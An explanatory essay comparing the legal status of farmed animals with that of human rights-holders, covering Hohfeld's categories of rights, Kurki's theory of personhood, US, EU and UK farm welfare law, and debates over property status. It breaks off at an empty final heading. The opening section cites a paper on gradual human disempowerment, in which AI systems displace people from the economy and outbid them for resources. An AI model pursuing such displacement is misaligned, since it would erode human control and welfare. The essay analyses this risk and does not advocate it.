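# Animals as legal property and humans as rights-holders and owners

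## What does the law mean by a thing, a person and an owner?

Legal systems in the Western tradition divide the world into persons and things. A legal person is a being or organization that can legally hold rights or duties of its own, such as a human or a company. A legal thing is an object of other people's rights, such as a chair or a cow. Farmed animals are things. People and companies own them, and the law protects them only against a narrow range of cruelty. Humans are persons who can hold rights, own property and go to court, and in most countries adults can vote.

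This difference bears on an argument about artificial intelligence in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, without any sudden takeover. In the milder economic outcome, people stay rich in absolute terms, through capital or government payments, while a growing share of economic activity serves goals other than their own. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs inside a wealthy economy. The paper compares people in this position to "cattle in an industrial farm", which depend for food and shelter on a system they cannot understand or affect.

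The comparison between humans and cattle is about influence, not ownership. The obvious objection is that farmers own cattle, whereas humans are owners. A cow has no bank account, lawyer or vote. This objection works only if a person's legal position would still bring influence, or at least safety, once other people and institutions no longer needed that person. That depends on what the law gives humans and withholds from cows, which is several separate entitlements.

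### Persons, things and the four kinds of right

The division between persons and things is ancient, but its strict form, in which nothing can be both, is more recent. The Roman jurist Gaius, in his *Institutes* of about AD 160, arranged the law under persons, things and actions (lawsuits). The emperor Justinian's lawyers kept this arrangement in *Book I. Of Persons* of their own *Institutes*. The Finnish legal theorist Visa Kurki, in *Legal Personhood* (2023), thinks lawyers are mistaken when they read it, as they often do, as sorting everything that exists into exclusive classes. Gaius was planning a textbook. His law of persons dealt with status, such as who was a Roman and who was the head of a household, and he discussed slaves under both persons and things. The strict division came from Renaissance scholars such as Hugues Doneau. Kant, Hegel and the German jurist Savigny later made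 it prominent, and John Austin, who had studied in Bonn, brought it into English legal thought.

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913) that lawyers used the word "rights" for four different relations. In each relation, whatever one party holds, another party has a matching position.

- A *claim-right* places a duty on someone else, owed to the holder: a landowner has a claim-right that a stranger stay off her field, and the stranger has a duty to stay off.
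- A *liberty*, which Hohfeld called a privilege, is the absence of a duty: the landowner may walk across her own field because she owes nobody a duty to keep off it.
- A *power* is the ability to change legal positions: she can sell the field, which ends her own rights in it and creates the buyer's.
- An *immunity* is protection against someone else changing one's legal position: her neighbour cannot sell her field, whatever he signs.

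A liberty to do something does not by itself oblige others to let you do it. Hohfeld imagined the owners of a shrimp salad telling a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not promise not to interfere. He wrongs nobody if he eats the salad, but the owners can hold on to the dish without wronging him. Much of what people call a right to earn a living is a liberty of this kind. Hohfeld criticised an English judge, Lord Lindley, for inferring from a man's liberty to earn his living in his own way that everyone else has a general duty not to obstruct him. That duty does not follow from the liberty, and an obligation on anybody to buy his work follows even less. The lack of an obligation to buy matters a good deal if a machine can do the work more cheaply.

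Each immunity holds only against particular parties, so an owner can be safe from other private people but not from the state. A landowner who is immune against her neighbour is still exposed to a sheriff with a court order to sell her land for debt. She may also be exposed to the tax collector, and Hohfeld noted that American courts had spent over a century on disputes about who was immune from taxation.

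### What a farmer has when he owns a pig

"Property" can mean a thing, such as a pig, or the legal relations that people have concerning that thing. Hohfeld preferred the second sense, and much later theory has followed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) describes ownership as a bundle of entitlements that vary from case to case. They usually include entitlements to possess, use, sell and destroy a thing, and to exclude other people from it.

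All five apply to a farmer's pig. The farmer may keep it in his barn and recover it from anyone who takes it. He may fatten it and breed from it, which is a liberty. He may sell it, which is a power, though the sale needs both his agreement and the buyer's. He may send it to slaughter. He may exclude everyone else, because they owe him a duty not to take or injure the pig without his consent. If a neighbour carelessly kills the pig, the neighbour owes the farmer its value but owes the pig nothing. Each of these relations is between people, and the pig is only what the relation is about.

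Ownership does not have to be absolute. The owner of a historic building may be free to run it as a shop or a hotel but not to demolish it. Anti-cruelty laws, which punish people for causing animals suffering that the law counts as unnecessary or unjustified, similarly limit what a farmer may do to his pig, but he still owns it.

Some theorists reject the bundle view because they hold that property is a direct relation between a person and a thing, or because they worry that dividing it into separate rights hides its importance to a free society. Those who accept the bundle disagree about which part matters most. Many say the right to exclude, while others say the owner's power to set the agenda for how the thing is used. This disagreement makes no difference to the pig, but it might matter to a human owner. Suppose a woman owns a factory in which AI systems make every decision, at a speed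 and complexity she cannot follow, as Kulveit and colleagues think could happen across the economy. She can still keep strangers out, so she has lost little of her ownership if exclusion is its core, but most of it if the core is setting the agenda.

How well ownership would protect anyone also depends on immunities and enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks down the standard title to a physical object into a liberty to use it, a claim-right to exclusive possession, a power to let others in and a power to transfer it. *‘Standard Jural Relations of Ownership’* adds immunities, which belong on the list because a title that anyone could cancel would give its owner little protection. Owners also rely on officials to enforce their title. In the encyclopedia's example, Jennifer owns a steel factory and her employees occupy it. She does not have to fight them, because she calls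 the police, who evict them at public expense.

### Personhood comes in degrees

On the traditional account, which Kurki calls the Orthodox View, a legal person is anyone who holds legal rights or duties, or has the capacity to hold them. This definition fits some cases badly. The law of the American South before the Civil War treated slaves as property, yet the state could prosecute them for crimes and they could appeal their convictions. Kurki also imagines a woman who can own property and sign contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequence. She has legal capacities, but it would be strange to call her a legal person without qualification.

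Kurki instead treats personhood, like ownership, as a cluster of separable entitlements, or "incidents". Some are passive, meaning that a holder doesn't need to be able to do anything to have them. They include protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity, the capacity to own property, freedom from being anyone's property, and standing, which is the entitlement to bring a matter before a court. The active incidents are the capacity to manage one's own legal affairs, for instance by making contracts, and responsibility for one's wrongs. A typical person holds most of these incidents, but not necessarily all. In Kurki's account, being a thing means being open to ownership, which is also a matter of degree.

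An infant has the passive incidents of legal personhood but none of the active ones. The law protects her life, she can inherit a house, and a representative can sue in her name, but she cannot sign a contract and nobody can hold her responsible for breaking a vase. She acquires the active incidents in stages. In Finland, the people who have custody of a child decide her religious affiliation until she is twelve. After that, they need her written consent to change it. From fifteen she can join or leave a religious community herself if they agree, and as an adult she decides alone.

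A company has a different set of legal rights and duties. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be made to pay damages, but it has no body for the law to protect. European human rights doctrine does not usually treat business companies as holders of human rights, whereas the US Supreme Court has given them some constitutional rights, including free speech. An adult citizen of sound mind has the full set of legal rights and duties.

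Infants are the best evidence that the law can protect people who aren't useful. An infant produces nothing and pays for nothing, yet the law protects her more closely than any pig. But she depends on a guardian, who in Kurki's analysis exercises her rights and carries out her duties, and is bound to do so for her benefit. Her case is therefore a precedent for protecting people who contribute nothing as long as capable people can act for them, but a much weaker one for a society in which no human could do so competently.

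Kurki grants that his theory has drawbacks. The Orthodox View draws a clear line where his is blurred, and Raffael Fasel, another legal scholar, has proposed keeping the line by defining persons as holders of fundamental rights. In the chapter *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, Kurki also sets out a puzzle about what a right is. Defining a right as any duty that serves someone's interests means that foetuses already have rights, while defining it as control over another's duty means that newborn babies have none. The cluster view is still more useful for comparing humans with farmed animals, because it allows each entitlement to be examined separately.

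Some people have been neither persons in any full sense nor things. In medieval England and Sweden, the community banished outlaws and stripped them of their rights, although nobody could own them. Freedom from being property therefore guaranteed very little on its own.

### The human position in four parts

Four parts of the human position matter most for the comparison with cattle: basic rights, property, votes, and standing to enforce the other three. Votes are not on Kurki's list of incidents. They are also not property, because a voter cannot transfer her vote and her creditors cannot seize it. In Hohfeld's terms, a vote is closest to a share in a power, because enough voters acting together can change who governs and, through the new government, the law.

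| | Adult citizen | Infant | Company | Farmed pig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rights | Yes | Yes | No life or body to protect; some constitutional rights in the US | No; limited protection from cruelty |
| Property | Yes | Yes, but others manage it | Yes | No; the pig is property |
| Vote | Yes | No | No | No |
| Standing | Yes | Yes, through a representative | Yes | No |

The only entry in the pig's column that could count as an entitlement is protection from cruelty. Some scholars, including Kurki, think animal welfare laws already give animals simple legal rights. Even on that view, the pig has no standing, so it depends on other people to enforce the law on its behalf. Pets do slightly better, because some US states let an owner leave money in a trust with a companion animal as the beneficiary. Kurki suggests that such an animal may already count as owning property. The parts are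 therefore separable, and the law can give one of them to an animal, as it has for pets whose owners care about them and have money to leave.

### Useful as a worker, useful as material

Besides their legal status, humans differ from farmed animals in their economic relevance, the degree to which others need a person's work, spending or cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues, who put great weight on economic relevance, argue that consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. In the US, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. They argue similarly that states need citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Most adults today have both legal entitlements and economic relevance, so it is hard to tell which keeps them safe.

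A pig has no economic relevance in this sense. The meat industry could not exist without pigs, but it needs their bodies and not their agreement. An employer has to offer a worker something because the worker can refuse the job or leave it. An ox pulling a plough works as hard as any labourer, but the farmer pays whoever sold him the ox. To be paid for being useful, a worker needs the liberty to refuse, the power to make a contract and freedom from being anyone's property. Where those are missing, the return goes to the owner, and being valuable can be a misfortune, as it is for pigs, which farmers confine and slaughter because they are worth money.

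In the harsher outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might still have legal entitlements that no cow has ever had. But a cow gets fed because its owner loses money if it starves, and these people would have no such owner.

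## What does the law protect farmed animals from, and who enforces it?

How much an anti-cruelty law protects a farmed animal depends on whether it covers the species, which suffering counts as unnecessary, and whether anyone enforces it. Broilers, the chickens raised for meat, are the obvious test case because Americans slaughter more than nine billion chickens a year, compared with about 130 million pigs and more than 30 million cattle. Birds make up about 98% of the land animals slaughtered in the country.

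### A broiler chicken under American law

A broiler hatches in an incubator and travels by truck, usually within a day or so, to a shed that holds 20,000 birds or more. The meat company normally owns the bird and its feed, while the farmer owns the shed and earns a fee for raising the flock. After six or seven weeks a crew catches the birds, packs them into crates and sends them to a slaughterhouse, where workers hang each bird upside down by its legs on a moving line. In most plants the line pulls the bird's head through electrified water to stun it, then carries the bird past a blade that cuts its neck and into a tank of scalding water that loosens its feathers.

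The Animal Welfare Act of 1966 is the main federal statute on the treatment of animals, but it does not apply at the hatchery or in the shed. It regulates laboratories, animal dealers and exhibitors, and its definition of an animal excludes poultry and livestock kept for food. No other federal statute sets welfare standards on farms, so the bird has no federal protection for nearly all of its life. Part of the explanation is constitutional. Bryant and Sullivan (2019) point out in *Why American Animal-Protective Legislation Does Not Always “Stick” and the Path Forward* that states have sovereignty over the property within their borders, and that federal legislation of any kind is hard to enact.

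The Twenty-Eight Hour Law, which dates from 1873, bars carriers from keeping animals in a vehicle for more than 28 hours in a row without unloading them for food, water and rest. The Department of Agriculture does not apply the law to birds. The law would rarely help broilers anyway, because companies place their farms close to their slaughterhouses and the trip takes less than a day.

The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act requires plants to make animals insensible to pain before killing them. It lists cattle, calves, horses, mules, sheep, swine and "other livestock", which the Department of Agriculture reads as excluding poultry. A group of consumers, slaughterhouse workers and animal welfare organizations challenged this reading, but in *Levine v. Vilsack* (2009) a federal appeals court held that they lacked standing and did not decide whether the Act covers poultry. Poultry slaughter is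 instead regulated under a food safety statute, the Poultry Products Inspection Act. The rules under it are mainly meant to keep bad meat off the market, but they also require plants to follow "good commercial practices", which include making sure that a bird has stopped breathing before it reaches the scalding tank.

That leaves the anti-cruelty law of the state where the shed is located. Georgia, for many years the leading broiler state, has a typical law that makes cruelty to animals a crime but does not prohibit agriculture, animal husbandry, butchering or food processing that other laws permit. Since no other law sets a welfare standard for the shed, nearly everything that happens there is permitted. David Wolfson noted in *Beyond the Law* (1996) that some states' anti-cruelty statutes excluded poultry altogether, at a time when birds already made up an estimated 95% of the farm animals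 slaughtered.

A worker who tortured a broiler for fun might still commit a crime in many states, but the company that owns the bird faces very little legal risk as long as it raises and kills the bird in the usual way.

### Cruelty as the industry defines it

Applying an anti-cruelty law requires deciding which suffering is necessary. The legal scholar Gary Francione, who blames the weakness of these laws on animals' status as property, argues that courts have based this decision on how the animal is used. On this reasoning, if people may eat cattle, then whatever makes cattle fitter for eating is necessary. In *Animals as Property*, Francione (1996) quotes the English judge Lord Coleridge, who wrote in *Ford v. Wiley* (1889) that a procedure may count as necessary if an animal cannot "be fitted for its ordinary use" without it.

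The outcome of *Ford v. Wiley* does not fit this argument well. The defendant, like other farmers in his area, had sawn the horns off adult cattle, which made the cattle easier to keep together and more valuable. Coleridge's court nevertheless held that he had acted cruelly, because the pain was out of proportion to the benefit. A vague standard therefore gives farm animals some protection, since a judge can rule that a common and profitable practice is cruel.

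A customary farming exemption removes that possibility by placing common or accepted farming practices outside the anti-cruelty law, however much they hurt the animals. Wolfson counted 28 states that had exempted practices described as "accepted", "common", "customary" or "normal", and concluded that these states had given farmers the power to define cruelty to their own animals. In *Foxes in the Hen House*, Wolfson and Mariann Sullivan (2004) argue that legislatures have in effect delegated a question of criminal law to the industry the law is supposed to restrain.

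Suppose a prosecutor charges a farmer with cruelty for cutting off part of his hens' beaks without pain relief, which farms do to stop hens injuring each other. Under an ordinary anti-cruelty law, the court would hear evidence about how much the procedure hurts, what it achieves and whether there is a gentler way. Under an exemption for common farming practices, the farmer only has to show that other farmers do it. A farmer who invents a painful procedure faces some legal risk while he is the only one using it, but the exemption protects him once enough other farmers adopt it. Wolfson warned that the exemption would let the industry develop new cruel practices without fear of the law.

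These exemptions removed legal protection that farm animals once had. Legislatures originally enacted anti-cruelty statutes with farm animals in mind, and Wolfson argues that the later amendments contradict that purpose. Blattner and Ammann, who study the effects of industrial farming on human rights, observe that lawmakers designed exemptions from animal and environmental law for small family farms, but that these exemptions now protect very large corporations.

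Repealing the exemptions would not by itself make common practices illegal. Francione notes that many statutes without an explicit exemption require proof of malice, which is almost impossible to show when a defendant can point to accepted practice. A prosecutor would also have to be willing to challenge practices used by an entire local industry.

New Jersey's Supreme Court did object to an exemption of this kind. In 1996 the state legislature had told the Department of Agriculture to write standards for the "humane" treatment of livestock. The department's rules, finished in 2005, protected any "routine husbandry practice", defined as one commonly taught at veterinary schools, agricultural colleges and similar institutions. Animal welfare groups sued. In *New Jersey Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals v. New Jersey Department of Agriculture* (2008), the court unanimously struck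 down the definition because the department had made no real attempt to find out whether the practices taught at those institutions were humane, as the legislature required.

The court also rejected the department's permission to dock the tails of dairy cattle, for which the evidence showed no real benefit, but it left in place the rules allowing crates for pregnant pigs and veal calves. The ruling depended on the word "humane" in one state's statute, so it gave courts elsewhere no power to overrule a legislature that had written "customary" instead.

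### Minimum standards in Europe and Britain

The European Union and the United Kingdom add detailed rules to the general ban on cruelty, so an inspector can check whether a shed meets a numerical standard without having to argue about what is necessary. Animals are property in Britain, as they are in America, but the legal scholar Michael Radford explained that Parliament had spent about 175 years restricting what owners may do with them. He was speaking at a conference published as Hoffman, Wolfson and colleagues' *The Legal Status of Nonhuman Animals* (2002). More recent British laws also impose positive duties. Under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which covers England and Wales, a person responsible for an animal must take reasonable steps to meet its needs, whether or not it is suffering.

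For a broiler, the main differences are these:

| | US federal law | EU | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum weight of birds per square metre | No limit | 33 kg, or up to 42 kg on extra conditions | 33 kg, or up to 39 kg on extra conditions |
| Food and water during transport | No rule for birds | Compulsory on journeys of 12 hours or more | Compulsory on journeys of 12 hours or more |
| Stunning before slaughter | No rule for birds | Compulsory, with a religious exception | Compulsory, with a religious exception |

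The European limits give broilers little space. At 33 kg per square metre, a 2.2 kg bird has slightly more floor than a sheet of A4 paper, and at 42 kg it has less. Laying hens and pigs have gained more. The EU banned bare "battery" cages for laying hens from 2012, though it still allows larger "enriched" cages with a nest and a perch. Since 2013 it has also banned individual stalls for pregnant pigs after the first four weeks of pregnancy, except around the time of birth. Britain banned these stalls completely in 1999.

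About 1.4 million people signed End the Cage Age, a petition against the remaining cages, using an EU procedure that obliges the European Commission to respond. In 2021 the Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023, but it did not. The organizers took it to court, and on 25 November 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by not publishing a new timetable. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) explains why this victory is narrow. The Commission has to keep its timetable up to date only while it still intends to act, and the court did not order it to ban anything. The institute fears that the Commission will respond to future petitions by promising less.

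A proposal to phase out cages for hens seems close. According to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026), a leaked draft would give existing producers twelve years to convert. If the law takes effect in 2028, they would have until about 2040, roughly 19 years after the Commission promised to act. The Commission was due to present the proposal on 9 December 2026, and the text could still change. Around 135 million hens, 34.5% of the EU flock, lived in enriched cages in 2025. The British government has proposed an earlier deadline of January 2032, which is also not final. Pigs will wait longer, since Compassion in World Farming's *It’s time to end cages* gives mid-2027 as the Commission's date for proposing new rules on them.

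### Who enforces the rules

American state anti-cruelty laws are criminal laws, so a case normally needs a prosecutor. David Favre, a law professor who spoke at the same conference as Radford, said that many prosecutors were unwilling to make cruelty a priority. Another speaker, the animal rights lawyer Steven Wise, guessed that there were a few hundred prosecutions under these laws, or a thousand at most, and that most involved dogs or cats. He compared this with the nine billion animals that Americans killed for food each year. These remarks, published by Hoffman and colleagues, date from 1999, and Wise's figure was a campaigner's estimate. But even if the true number were ten times higher, a farm's risk of prosecution would be negligible.

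Other people can rarely sue to protect farmed animals, since the animals have no standing of their own. North Carolina is unusual in letting any person ask a civil court to stop cruelty, but it exempts lawful livestock and poultry production. Federal courts require plaintiffs to show that they were injured themselves. In 1998, a federal court allowed a man to challenge federal rules on zoo primates because he had visited a zoo and been distressed by the animals' condition. This kind of claim is of little use for protecting broiler chickens, because the public does not visit the sheds where they are kept.

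Government inspectors see the birds at the slaughterhouse, but their main job there is to check carcasses. In 2013 the *Washington Post* reported from Department of Agriculture records that nearly a million chickens and turkeys a year, or roughly one bird in nine thousand, went into the scalding tank alive after the stunner and the blade had both missed them. If plants treated pigs or cattle this way, inspectors could stop the line under the Humane Methods of Slaughter Act, but for birds they have only the weaker rule on good commercial practices.

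Enforcement is also weak in the countries with better rules. In England and Wales anyone may bring a private prosecution for cruelty, and the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA), a charity, has long done so. Local councils and a government agency inspect farms. In 2022 the Animal Law Foundation, a British legal charity, and the campaign group Animal Equality reported that officials inspected fewer than 3% of UK farms a year, and that well under 1% of complaints led to a prosecution. If officials spread their visits evenly, a farm would go more than thirty years between inspections. They concentrate on farms they consider risky, so the figures understate the chance of catching the worst offenders, but most farmers are still left to police themselves. The EU has banned routine tail docking of pigs for decades, yet most pigs there still have their tails docked.

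British charities can get a court to hear their arguments. EU and English rules allow farmers to keep an animal only if its genetic makeup lets it live without harm to its health or welfare. The Humane League UK, another charity, argued that the government was unlawfully tolerating breeds of broiler that grow too fast for their bodies. It lost in the Court of Appeal in December 2024, but the judges considered what the rule meant, whereas the American court in *Levine* never considered the meaning of the statute at issue.

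Because inspectors come so seldom, much of what the public knows about farms comes from activists who take jobs there and film in secret. Several US states have responded with what critics call "ag-gag" laws, which make it a crime to film on a farm without permission or to lie to get in. Idaho passed one in 2014 after an activist's video showed workers beating dairy cows. In 2018, a federal appeals court struck down the law's ban on recording as a violation of free speech but upheld some of its provisions on deception. Another appeals court has upheld parts of Iowa's laws. *Big-Ag Exceptionalism*, a law review article, places these statutes among a wider set of special protections for the industry, including stronger protections under trespass and libel law. England, by contrast, required slaughterhouses in 2018 to install cameras wherever there are live animals and to let official vets see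 the footage.

### Would owners protect the animals anyway?

Farmers respond that an animal's owner has more reason than anyone to look after it. Francione reports that food producers argue abused animals would not yield meat in the quantity and quality that modern farms achieve. On this view, inspectors are scarce because they are mostly unnecessary.

Owners have a financial reason to keep their animals alive and healthy. A dead broiler earns nothing, an infection can wipe out a flock, and a ventilation failure on a hot day can kill thousands of birds in an afternoon. Owners spend heavily on vaccines, heating and clean water without any law requiring it. The American Association of Swine Veterinarians objects to blanket rules on housing pregnant sows, which fight when kept in groups. It told Agri-Pulse, a farming news service, that the choice between stalls and group pens should depend on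 the herd and the farm, and it thinks banning either may sometimes leave animals worse off.

But owners profit from the whole business, and an individual animal can suffer badly without reducing the profit. Male chicks of egg-laying breeds, for example, will never lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so hatcheries kill them on their first day, around 330 million a year in the EU. Hatcheries could avoid this by testing the sex of embryos in the egg. According to a leaked European Commission draft described by FarmingUK, that would cost about 0.1 euro cents per egg, or 30 cents a year for a hen that lays 300 eggs. In most of Europe, this saving has been enough for hatcheries to keep killing the chicks.

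Broilers suffer from the fast growth their owners want. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta raised a 1957 strain of chicken and a 2005 commercial strain on the same feed. At eight weeks the modern birds weighed more than four times as much. Their legs have not strengthened enough to match. Toby Knowles and colleagues at the University of Bristol examined 51,000 British broilers in 2008 and found that over a quarter walked badly at about 40 days old, and that around 3% could hardly walk. Owners can still sell a lame bird that reaches slaughter weight, so they lose money only on those that die or that inspectors reject.

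Crowding works similarly. Adding birds to a shed may slow each one's growth a little, but the shed produces more meat in total until the losses outweigh the meat from the extra birds. There is no reason to expect the owner to stop at a number that keeps the birds comfortable.

An owner's interest usually keeps an animal fed, but the parents of broilers are an exception. They carry the same genes for appetite and growth as broilers, and have to live much longer. They would become too heavy to breed well if they ate as much as they wanted, so farms keep them hungry for much of their early life by feeding them a fraction of that amount.

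### Protection by vote

Farmed animals have usually gained protection against their owners' interests because human voters or their representatives wanted it. California's Proposition 12 is the best-known example. More than 7.5 million Californians, or 63% of those voting, approved it in 2018, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded* (2026). The measure forbids confining a breeding pig, a veal calf or a laying hen so tightly that it cannot lie down, stand up, stretch its limbs or turn around. It also sets minimum floor space, which for a sow is 24 square feet, but it does not cover chickens raised for meat.

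The law works mainly by banning sales. Shops in California may not sell pork from the offspring of a sow kept in a smaller space, wherever she lived. Very little of the pork Californians eat is produced in the state, so the voters were mostly regulating farms elsewhere. Pork producers sued, arguing that the US Constitution leaves trade between states to Congress and stops one state from dictating how farmers in other states work. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the producers had not accused California of favouring its own farmers, and that a state law is not invalid merely because it affects business in other states. He added that the producers could still take their case to Congress.

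Pork producers say that a patchwork of state rules on animal housing is costly and threatens farms' survival, according to Pork Business' *Pork Producers “Deeply Disappointed” by Stalled 2026 Farm Bill* (2026). In 2025 Representative Ashley Hinson introduced the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop states from applying such rules to meat from outside their borders. The ASPCA, an American animal welfare charity, calls it a rebranding of an earlier, unpopular bill. Supporters then put nearly identical wording into the farm bill, a large package of agricultural and food aid programmes that Congress is supposed to renew about every five years. The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *OPPOSE* (2026) records that a House committee blocked a bipartisan attempt to remove the wording, and that the House passed the bill by 224 votes to 200 on 30 April 2026.

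According to Amundson and Block (2026), who campaigned against the provision, the Senate's agriculture committee left it out of the version of the bill it passed by 12 votes to 11. In December the House committee's chairman, Glenn Thompson, was still insisting on some form of the provision, while a group of his fellow Republicans warned that it could keep the bill from passing, according to a Politico report carried in SEJ's *House Republicans Say Save Our Bacon Push Could Tank Farm Bill Talks* (2026). On 6 December negotiators released an agreed text without the provision. Congress had until 11 December to pass that text as part of a wider spending package.

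Concern for pigs was only part of the reason Proposition 12 survived. Cameron (2026), in *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China*, reports that Republicans who opposed overriding it cited states' rights and didn't want to help Smithfield Foods, a pork company with Chinese owners. Others feared losing Democratic votes for the rest of the bill. The pork industry was also split. Farmers who have already paid for bigger pens have a commercial reason to want the rule kept. Brent Hershey, a Pennsylvania pig farmer certified to sell under Proposition 12, travelled to Washington at least five times to speak to lawmakers. He told Sentient, a news site that covers farming, that the dispute was "absolute civil war in the pig industry".

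In Hohfeld's terms, the sows have no immunity, because Congress can cancel their protection whenever enough members want to. State legislatures did this when they exempted customary farming from laws that had covered it. A human minority can also lose its protection this way, but its members can vote, campaign, bargain with other groups and challenge the result in court.

In September 2022, 62.9% of Swiss voters rejected a much broader protection. The initiative would have amended the constitution to end factory farming and given farms up to 25 years to meet standards at least as strict as those of a leading Swiss organic label. It would also have applied to imports. Switzerland already had some of the strictest farm rules in the world and had got rid of battery cages three decades earlier. The government opposed the initiative, warning that it would raise food prices and conflict with trade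 agreements.

That is almost exactly the share that had approved Proposition 12 in California. The electorates were different, but so were the proposals. California's measure gave three kinds of animal room to turn around and changed the price of eggs, veal and some pork. The Swiss proposal would have affected most of the animal products people buy. It seems likely that many voters will pay something to spare animals the worst treatment, but that their support falls quickly as the price rises.

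## Is protection weak because animals are property?

American law gives broiler chickens almost no protection, and it also treats them as property. If the protection is weak because they are property, humans are safe from similar treatment as long as nobody can own them. But if it is weak because chickens have no political power and people make money from killing them, a human who had become powerless would be much less protected by not being property. Legal scholars have argued about this since the 1990s, and most of the evidence favours the second explanation.

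### How ownership could tilt the balance

Francione uses the term legal welfarism for a system that regulates how people treat animals while keeping the animals as property. He thinks such a system is bound to fail. Suppose a farmer castrates piglets because the meat of uncastrated males can smell bad, and does it without pain relief to save money. An anti-cruelty law seems to require the court to weigh the farmer's interest against the piglet's, and to forbid the pain if it is unnecessary. Francione calls this weighing an illusion, because the farmer has a right to own and use his property, and anyone who wants to stop him needs a good reason. The piglet has no rights and, as property, it exists in law as a means to someone else's ends.

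Francione argues that because animals are property, courts let the accepted use of an animal settle which suffering is "necessary". The law offers no procedure for challenging the use itself. Courts defer to the farmer on whether castration helps to produce pork, because they assume that an owner is the best judge of what his property is worth and will not damage it for no reason. Any suffering that efficient use requires therefore counts as necessary. In his view, the law lets people trade away every interest of an animal for a benefit, except its interest in avoiding completely pointless harm.

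Francione would accept some reforms short of ending ownership, but they have to be bans. A ban on testing weapons on animals would protect them however much the military lost, whereas a rule requiring larger laboratory cages only regulates experiments and lets them continue. He doubts that judges or legislators will lead the way, because judges protect property and legislators depend on people who profit from animals. Much of the public would first have to accept that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify killing for it. On this view, public opinion is the biggest obstacle, and his critics agree.

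### Would ending ownership end exploitation?

The British political scientist Robert Garner, in *Political Ideology and the Legal Status of Animals*, argues that ending ownership would not be enough to stop people exploiting animals, and that countries can protect them fairly well while animals remain property. People hunt wild animals even though no one privately owns them. Britain's general cruelty statute of 1911 gave owned animals more protection than wild ones, because it covered only animals in captivity. It made beating a dog to death a crime, but Parliament did not outlaw the same cruelty to a wild hedgehog until 1996. Land ownership can even help wild animals. The League Against Cruel Sports, a British campaign group, bought about 2,000 acres in the West of England to keep hunts out.

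Garner also compares Britain with the United States. Animals are property in both, yet Britain protects them better, as its rules on broiler chickens still show. He attributes the difference to a more powerful American animal industry, a less sympathetic public and a stronger belief that the state should leave owners alone. The same belief affects gun laws. Britain outlawed handguns just over a year after the 1996 school shooting in Dunblane, while American politicians have repeatedly declined to restrict them.

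Garner thinks part of the explanation is a kind of liberalism he associates with the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that the principles of justice cover only beings capable of a sense of justice. He accepted that cruelty to animals is wrong, but placed it outside the theory of justice. Garner argues that this makes the treatment of animals a matter of private conscience, so a shopper may choose free-range eggs but may not impose that choice on anyone else.

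The comparison between Britain and America shows that property status does not determine how well a country protects animals. But both countries treat animals as property, and that could still explain what their laws have in common, such as allowing a farmer to kill a healthy pig whenever it suits him. Garner accepts that owners start with an advantage, since anyone who wants to restrict them has to make the case each time. Looking at animals that nobody owns and animals whose owners love them helps show how much this advantage matters.

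### Fish, whales and dogs

Prall (2025), in *Animal Rights Before Legal Personhood*, cites an estimate that fishing fleets catch between 0.97 and 2.74 trillion fish a year. That is more than ten times the number of land animals that farms slaughter. Nobody owns wild fish before the catch, and hardly any laws regulate how crews kill them. A defender of Francione could answer that the fish can still become property. In *Living Property*, the American law professor David Favre (2010) describes the common-law rule that a wild animal becomes the property of whoever captures or kills it.

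Property status does not explain why the whales in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008) were weakly protected. Environmental groups had sued the US Navy over training exercises off California, because its loud sonar could injure whales and dolphins. Nobody owned these animals, and no property right was at stake. Lower courts restricted the exercises, but the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions that the Navy challenged. It held that the balance of interests tipped "strongly in favor of the Navy", and it counted the possible injury to the animals mainly as a loss to the people who study and observe them.

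In *Towards a Theory of Legal Animal Rights* (2020), the legal scholar Saskia Stucki offers an explanation that fits this case better than Francione's. When courts weigh human interests against those of animals, the human interests are backed by strong rights, such as economic, religious and property rights. Animals' interests are backed at best by an ordinary welfare statute, and courts give more weight to interests backed by rights. On this account, protection is weak because animals lack strong rights, whether or not anyone owns them. National defence is a weighty interest, though, so the whales might have lost even if they had rights.

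Dogs show that an animal can gain protection while it is becoming property. English common law protected cattle and sheep as valuable goods, but taking a dog was not theft because dogs were considered worthless. Favre notes that this lasted into the early 1900s in America, so a woman whose dog was stolen could not call the police. New York's cruelty law of 1867 protected dogs from torture before their owners had full property rights in them. Dogs have since become property like any other, and the penalties for hurting them have grown. Only seven states treated any cruelty to animals as a felony in 1993, but all fifty did by 2014, according to *Animals as More Than “Mere Things,” But Still Property* by the American law professor Richard Cupp (2016).

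How far the law protects an owned animal depends heavily on the purpose of the person handling it. In one of Favre's examples, a young man who sets fire to his neighbour's dog because he wants to smell burning flesh commits a crime in every state. A university researcher who burns a dog's skin to study how it heals commits no crime, because cruelty laws exempt scientific experiments. Both dogs are property. The federal Animal Welfare Act sets standards for housing and caring for laboratory dogs, but it excludes rats and mice bred for research, which make up the great majority of laboratory animals. Rats are property just as dogs are, but they are cheaper, scientists use far more of them, and fewer people are fond of them.

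Pets still lose some protection because they are property. In *Strickland v. Medlen* (2013), the Supreme Court of Texas held that the owners of a dog that an animal shelter had killed by mistake could not claim damages for what the dog meant to them. As with other personal property, damages are usually based on market value, and an elderly mongrel has almost none. Someone who carelessly kills a much-loved dog may therefore owe its owners very little.

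### Countries that declared animals are not things

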